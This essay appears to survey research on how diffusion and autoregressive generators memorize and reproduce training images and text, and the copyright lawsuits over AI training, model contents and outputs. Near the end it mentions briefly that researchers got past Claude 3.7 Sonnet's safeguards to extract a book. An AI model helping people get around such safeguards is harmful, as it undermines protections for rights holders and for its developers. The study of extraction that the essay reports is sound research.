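Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, show that copying falls sharply as the training set grows. They trained small diffusion models for 100,000 steps each on parts of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs. They then generated 500 pictures with each model and counted those that nearly matched a training picture pixel for pixel.

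| Training pictures | Copies among 500 outputs |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

Training the 1,000-picture model three times as long raised the number of copies from 2 to 24, as expected from Bonnaire's results. "Nothing more" is therefore too strong, because the same design can be a copying machine or produce no detectable copies, depending on how many pictures it is trained on and for how long.

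### Copies from Stable Diffusion

Even commercial models trained on millions of pictures can copy some of them, especially since a dataset collected from the web contains some pictures hundreds of times. Nasr and colleagues, whose study produced the Ann Graham Lotz example, selected the 350,000 most duplicated pictures among the 160 million used to train Stable Diffusion and gave the model each caption 500 times. They then searched the resulting 175 million images for groups of at least ten near-identical ones. They confirmed 94 copies of training pictures with a distance measure, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109.

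The researchers recovered 109 of the 350,000 pictures they targeted, or about one in 3,200. Dividing 109 by 175 million would be misleading, because the 109 are different training pictures and the model had output each of them many times. The one-in-3,200 rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers had chosen the pictures most likely to be memorized, while their method missed any that the model reproduced only occasionally. Most of the pictures they recovered had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data.

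Image generators can sometimes memorize a picture that appears only once in their training data. Nasr and colleagues tested Google's Imagen, which is larger than Stable Diffusion and was trained for longer on a smaller dataset. They extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures and 3 of 500 unusual pictures that each appeared only once. The same search for unusual pictures found none in Stable Diffusion, even after 10,000 attempts.

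Many of the copies are also inexact. In 2026 Majhi and Bagchi tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 1,826 prompts that other researchers had already found to trigger memorized pictures. Only 39 of the resulting images, or 2.1 percent, matched a training picture at the pixel level. Most of the others that resembled their source shared its layout. Majhi and Bagchi then used a measure that detects such likenesses and compared the results with those for 300 ordinary captions. They confirmed that the model typically copied 36 of the 61 source pictures they could still obtain. When they looked for occasional strong copies instead, the number rose to about 46.

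### Templates and composites

Developers have since removed many duplicates from their training data, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) treats verbatim memorization as much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data. A looser kind of copying remains, which Webster (2023) called "template verbatims" in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, in which the model reproduces a training picture largely intact but changes one part, such as the pattern on a rug. Webster obtained template verbatims from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, among other models.

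*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) traces many of these templates to online shops that print designs on demand. A shop takes one photograph of a model in a T-shirt, then uses software to paste thousands of designs onto the photograph with masks. The pictures differ enough that a search for duplicates misses them, but they all show the same model in the same pose. Bupe's equation almost literally describes how the shops made these pictures, with one mask for the photograph and another for the design. A generator that learns to change only the design has learned to imitate masking that was already in its training data.

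Yarkoni and colleagues wrote their prompts from 108 product phrases collected from shopping sites, not from training captions. They added words such as "floral" or "galaxy" and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4. Forty-three of the phrases yielded at least one template, and they identified 67 templates in all. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person.

Some outputs combined pieces of two or three photographs. One had a tattoo from one person and hair from another. This is the best evidence for Bupe's equation in a finished picture, since one can identify both sources and roughly draw the masks. Yarkoni and colleagues also produced such combinations deliberately by training Stable Diffusion further on a few mock-up photographs of coffee mugs with different designs. With realistic mock-ups, the model no longer reproduced any template exactly, but it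 still mixed elements of different templates.

They speculate that other outputs may combine much subtler fragments of many more pictures. That would be very difficult to check, because nobody could trace the fragments. Kadkhodaie's results with paired networks give reason to doubt this, at least with large and varied training sets. If an output stays the same when all the possible sources change, it doesn't depend on any particular one of them.

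Yarkoni and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney v6.1 with phrases that had worked on the old model. All three still produced recognizable templates, though to a lesser extent. The test probably understates memorization in the newer models, because phrases chosen for their effect on an older model won't reveal templates that only the newer ones memorized. It also gives no overall rate of memorization. As *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, earlier extraction methods relied on aids such as captions, access to the training set or large-scale filtering, and outsiders usually lack the training set for commercial generators.

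### Generators that do not work on pixels

Another problem with "pixel blending" is that many generators don't denoise pixels. Like Sora, Stable Diffusion works on compressed versions of its training data, called latents. The diffusion model learns to denoise these, and a decoder turns the finished latent into a picture. In *Building Generative Image & Video Models at Scale* (2026), Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind describes compression as one of the basic choices in building a generator. In the transcript published by AI Engineer, he describes running diffusion directly on pixels as "what we did at the start".

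Averaging two latents generally doesn't give the latent of a cross-faded picture, because the decoder does more than add up weighted pixels. The point halfway between the latents of two faces may decode to a third, sharp face. Bupe's equation could still describe an average of latents, but the masks would no longer correspond to regions or brightness in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli's patchwork doesn't directly apply either, since they developed it for convolutional models that work on pixels.

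Models that denoise latents can also copy training pictures. A perfect denoiser of latents would end on the latent of a training picture, which the decoder would turn into a near-copy. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) follows this process in Stable Diffusion by encoding a training picture and comparing its latent with the model's guess at every denoising step. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained Stable Diffusion v2.1 further and found that memorization began late, as Bonnaire and colleagues had seen in small networks. By the end of this training, the outputs' average similarity to their nearest training pictures had doubled.

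Some image generators don't use diffusion. Two months before Bupe's thread, the davidyat.es blog post *Adventures in pixel space* (2025) noted that the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o was autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. Bupe's equation describes a denoising average, which such a model doesn't compute, but the model can still memorize training pictures. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) extracted 698 training pictures from one autoregressive generator, VAR-d30, with far less computation than extraction from diffusion models had required. Five of those pictures also came out of a second autoregressive model, RAR-XXL. The researchers suspect that an unusual background in the first part of a training picture leads the model to complete that particular picture.

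## Consent, copyright and the complaints of artists and authors

Bupe's only known statement on consent is a question in the Sora thread about what OpenAI had trained the model on and whether anyone had agreed. The surviving posts don't show what Bupe thinks artists and authors are owed, or whether Bupe believes the companies broke the law.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex made the moral complaint more fully in remarks printed by The Art Newspaper (2024). Newton-Rex said that AI companies need people, compute and data, and that they sometimes spend $1 million on an engineer and up to $1 billion on a model but expect to get the data for free. This complaint would be just as strong against a model that never reproduced a sentence of anyone's work.

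Using work without permission does not always infringe copyright. In the United States, for example, the fair use doctrine permits some copying without a licence. An illustrator may feel robbed when a generator imitates their style, but copyright does not protect style. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, call concerns about consent and pay legitimate but "analytically distinct" from infringement, and suggest that regulation or contracts might address them. The Yale Law Journal essay *ARTificial* likewise argues that copyright might not be the right policy tool for the consequences of generative AI, which for artists include problems of consent, attribution and fair compensation.

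Artists and authors have nevertheless turned mostly to copyright law. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. The suits raise three questions: whether developers could lawfully copy the works for training, whether the trained model contains a copy, and whether a particular output infringes. Bupe's point about consent bears on the first question, the lookup picture on the second, and the claim about remixing on the third.

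### Copying works for training

A developer has to copy works to train a model on them. According to Lemley and Cooper, AI companies concede that their training data contains copies and defend the copying as fair use. The developer makes the same copies whether the finished model interpolates, blends pixels or does something more sophisticated. American courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it.

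The best argument that training is fair use starts from the purpose of copyright, which is to encourage new works. New works draw on old ones, so the law protects an author's expression but leaves facts, ideas and methods free to use. A program uses the copies in a training dataset to work out how words or pixels tend to go together, and nobody reads them for pleasure. If the finished model gives users none of the author's expression, no reader has obtained the book without paying. Haviv and colleagues list several legal scholars who consider training fair use, including Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Mark Lemley.

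Judge William Alsup accepted much of this in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the developer of the Claude models. He ruled in June 2025 that it was fair use to train on the books and to scan lawfully bought print books into searchable files. But Anthropic had also built a library of pirated books, and Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that he ruled this was not fair use.

Anthropic settled a copyright case with authors for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. A UBC Wiki page puts the payment at $3,000 a book, which implies about half a million books. The publisher of *Chicken Soup for the Soul* opted out of the settlement and sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several other companies in March over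 pirated copies of its books, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026).

Alsup's ruling distinguishes between bought and pirated books, but no author had agreed to either use, so the settlement was not a victory on consent. On his reasoning, Anthropic could have trained on the books without anyone's permission if it had bought and scanned a second-hand copy of each.

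In the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but emphasized that the authors had presented too little evidence about the market for their books. He took seriously the argument that a model trained on novels can flood the market with competing novels and reduce sales of the originals, even if the new novels copy nothing from them. Alsup had dismissed a similar argument by comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because schoolchildren could not produce books as quickly or in such numbers as a model can.

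The two judges disagree about what counts as harm. Copyright does not ordinarily protect novelists from competition by other people's original novels, which supports Alsup's view. But the developer, unlike a rival novelist, had to copy the books in full to build the product that competes with them, and under the fourth fair-use factor, courts must consider the effect of such copying on the market. Sales figures are needed to show whether the harm is large, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* did not supply them. The market-harm argument has succeeded where the competition was more direct. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a Delaware court rejected fair use primarily because Ross had trained on Thomson Reuters' case summaries to build a rival legal research service.

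Trial courts made these decisions, and other courts needn't follow them. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that the judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing on 30 October 2026.

A German court considered American law and reached the opposite result. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued the American music generator Suno in Munich. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court spent 30 pages on fair use and held that Suno had infringed by copying songs for training in the United States. Suno had scraped the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions, so it had no lawful access to them. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

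European Union law comes closer to requiring consent. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for "text and data mining", the automated analysis of text and data, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. Lawyers disagree about whether this exception covers training generative models.

Bupe's question about the contents of the training data matters because a copyright owner who wants to sue over training first has to show that the work was in the data. The first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court illustrates this. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, accused Google of training its Gemini models on news articles from the publisher's websites. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court on 3 November 2026 not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had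 used those articles. He still addressed training provisionally and considers that it involves acts of reproduction. His advice does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

### Whether the trained model is a copy

The second question matters a great deal. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model contains a copy of a novel in the legal sense, then making the model was an act of copying, and so is every later download of its parameters. This would be true even if no user ever asked for the novel. The developer could still argue fair use, but would have to defend the model itself as well as the dataset.

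American courts have not decided this point, but they have rejected the broader claim that a model is a "derivative work" (an adaptation, like a translation or a film version) of everything in its training data. One such ruling came in 2023 in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The artists who brought the case called the image generator Stable Diffusion a "collage tool" in their complaint, which is close to Bupe's description of diffusion models as pixel blending.

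The artists' amended complaint quotes Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, who boasted in 2022 that the company had "squished" 2 billion images, or a hundred terabytes, into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image. One byte can distinguish only 256 possibilities, so the file cannot hold a recognizable copy of every picture, although the boast sounds like an admission that it does. It can hold copies of a small number of them, as the extraction of 109 training pictures from Stable Diffusion showed.

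*Andersen* was filed in January 2023 but is still at an early stage. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the copyright claims are going ahead against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. On 29 September 2027, the judge will hear arguments about whether the artists may sue on behalf of a class and whether he can decide the case without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

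In November 2025, two European courts ruled within days of each other on whether a generative AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics that it also produced as output. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the picture agency's photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

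Both courts could be right on the facts. The lyrics of a popular song appear on many websites, and duplication makes memorization more likely, while no one has managed to extract copies of most of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. It would be a problem if later courts treated either result as a finding about models in general. In the Suno case, the Munich court again found a copy inside the model. It compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, formats that discard some detail, and The Freelance describes this comparison as a direct contradiction of the *Getty* ruling.

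Matthew Sag, a law professor, objects to that comparison. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, he writes that training is compression as computer scientists use the word, but that most people take it to mean making a smaller file that sounds or looks like the original. MP3 encoding follows fixed rules and discards the same kinds of detail from every recording. A language model may keep almost all of one book and almost nothing of another, and nobody can predict exactly which books it will keep.

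Sag quotes how the authors in *Bartz* used the word. Their lawyer explained an expert's view that training resembles "lossy compression", like putting a giant file into a ZIP file, and concluded that a model repeats its training data and transforms nothing. A ZIP file is a poor example because its compression is lossless. The larger mistake is to infer from some memorized works that the model holds all the works it was trained on in the same way. Sag doesn't deny that memorization can matter, but says courts must ask how much memorization occurs and whether it reaches the products people use.

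Cooper and Grimmelmann take the opposing view of memorized works, arguing that a model that has memorized a work is legally a copy of it, even if nobody can point to the part of the file where the text is stored. American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which it can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", if necessary with the aid of a machine. A hard drive holding the model's parameters is a material object, and the extraction experiments are a way of reproducing the work from it. The United States Copyright Office also treats whatever the parameters contain as a fixed copy, though Lemley and Cooper observe that the Office cites no case for this.

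Haviv and colleagues reply that containing a work's information does not by itself make a file a copy. An encrypted PDF that nobody has the key to contains as much information as the readable version, but is arguably not a copy. Ordinary software can open a PDF or play an MP3, while extracting a work from a model is unreliable and requires a researcher who already knows the work and sets out to recover it. Courts have also said that whoever chooses to make a copy is the person who makes it. In a case about remote video recorders, for example, the court held that the subscribers who pressed the button made the recordings, not the cable company.

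This objection is strong against experiments that need long quotations from the work or captions copied from the training set, but weak against the *Harry Potter* result, where Llama 3.1 70B needed only the first few characters and the chapter headings. Lemley and Cooper add that the model always picked the most likely next token in this experiment, so the same prompt gave the same book every time.

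Lemley and Cooper expect courts to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley formerly represented the defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.) By this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of the first *Harry Potter* book but not of *Sandman Slim*. Commercial models are a harder case, because the researchers who recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to get past its safeguards first. A court would have to decide whether extraction of this kind counts as straightforward.

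Bupe's picture of a model as a lookup table would settle the dispute if it were literally true. Haviv and colleagues accept that a nearest-neighbour model, which stores its training examples, contains copies. Lemley and Cooper allow that a language model's behaviour can be related mathematically to a lookup table that returns its entries at random, although the model doesn't store text that way. But a table of next-word probabilities is different from a table of books, and for most books the probability of getting the text back is negligible.

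### When an output infringes

An output infringes if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in an earlier work, the person who made it had access to that work, and no exception applies. Calling the output a product of "remixing" doesn't establish whether it shares protected expression with the earlier work or only style. A picture that copies a living painter's palette and brushwork may take only style, but a picture that copies a character may infringe even if every pixel is new.

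Haviv and colleagues describe copyright protection on a scale from thin to thick. Works made up mostly of facts or conventional elements have thin protection, which covers only literal or nearly literal copying. Novels with developed characters and plots have thick protection, which can extend to a retelling in different words. Memorization is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. A model can reproduce a memorized telephone number without infringing copyright, and it can infringe by drawing Super Mario in a scene that nobody has drawn before.

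On this scale, the best evidence for Bupe's blending equation supports a relatively weak infringement claim. The clearest composites came from online shops' mock-ups. Product photographs generally have thin protection, and Haviv and colleagues think the stock elements in such mock-ups have arguably become too generic to protect. The *Simpsons* clip and the Darth Vader pictures would support a stronger infringement claim, but they are much weaker evidence of blending because nobody can identify the frames they came from.

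Courts have treated claims about specific outputs differently from claims about all outputs. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a California court dismissed the argument that every output of a model trained on the plaintiffs' books is an infringing derivative work. This is the closest any of these cases has come to ruling on the idea that everything a model produces is a remix of its training data. In *The New York Times v. Microsoft*, a suit that also names OpenAI, a New York court in 2025 refused to dismiss the claim that outputs were substantially similar to the newspaper's articles. The same court let a group of authors go ahead with a similar claim about some of ChatGPT's outputs. The New York decisions allowed the plaintiffs to try to prove infringement but did not find it.

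The *Times* has chosen its examples well, because news articles that mainly convey facts have thin copyright protection. A summary of the taxi investigation might be lawful, but reproducing several paragraphs word for word would not be. With a novel, even a retelling may infringe. GPT-4.1's reworded scene from *A Game of Thrones* scored as no extraction in the experiment, but it would be a serious matter in court.

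A plaintiff must also show that the company, and not just its user, is responsible. OpenAI has called the newspaper's prompts a misuse of ChatGPT. The image generator Midjourney makes a similar defence in the suit brought by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, Midjourney relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for what their customers do. The studios answer that the decision doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement. The dispute was still pending in August 2026.

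Some outputs can infringe rights even when the protected text isn't stored in the model's parameters. Many chatbots answer a question by searching the web, fetching news articles and writing a response from them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports Advocate General Szpunar's opinion that this can infringe press publishers' rights in certain circumstances. Such a claim doesn't depend on how the model was trained, because the chatbot retrieves the article when it answers.

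### What the interpolation thesis does for plaintiffs

Bupe's account of how models work may help defendants more than plaintiffs. A curve fitted through thousands of novels mostly captures what they have in common, such as grammar, genre conventions and the usual shape of a chase scene. These are the parts of a book that copyright protects least. In its case with the music publishers, Anthropic similarly described training as learning "statistical correlations", to make the point that correlations aren't anybody's expression.

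Bupe's low opinion of the technology also fits awkwardly with the argument from market harm. That argument depends on models producing novels or pictures good enough for people to buy instead of the originals. A critic can hold both views, since cheap imitations sometimes displace better work, but the worse the imitations are, the harder it is to show lost sales.

Plaintiffs have a stronger case when interpolation is a poor description of what the model does, because the fitted curve passes so close to one work that the model reproduces it. An infringement claim concerns a specific work, so generalizing from a million other works is no defence to a claim over one memorized novel. Equally, memorizing other works does not support a claim over a novel the model did not memorize. The case against Meta is named after Kadrey, but on the evidence of *Sandman Slim* he would have a much weaker claim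 over copies inside Llama 3.1 70B than J. K. Rowling, who is not a plaintiff.

This unevenness is a particular problem for class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of thousands. The copyright owners in *Bartz* could show a common injury because Anthropic had downloaded all their books from pirate libraries. A class that based its claim on copies inside the model would need evidence for each work.
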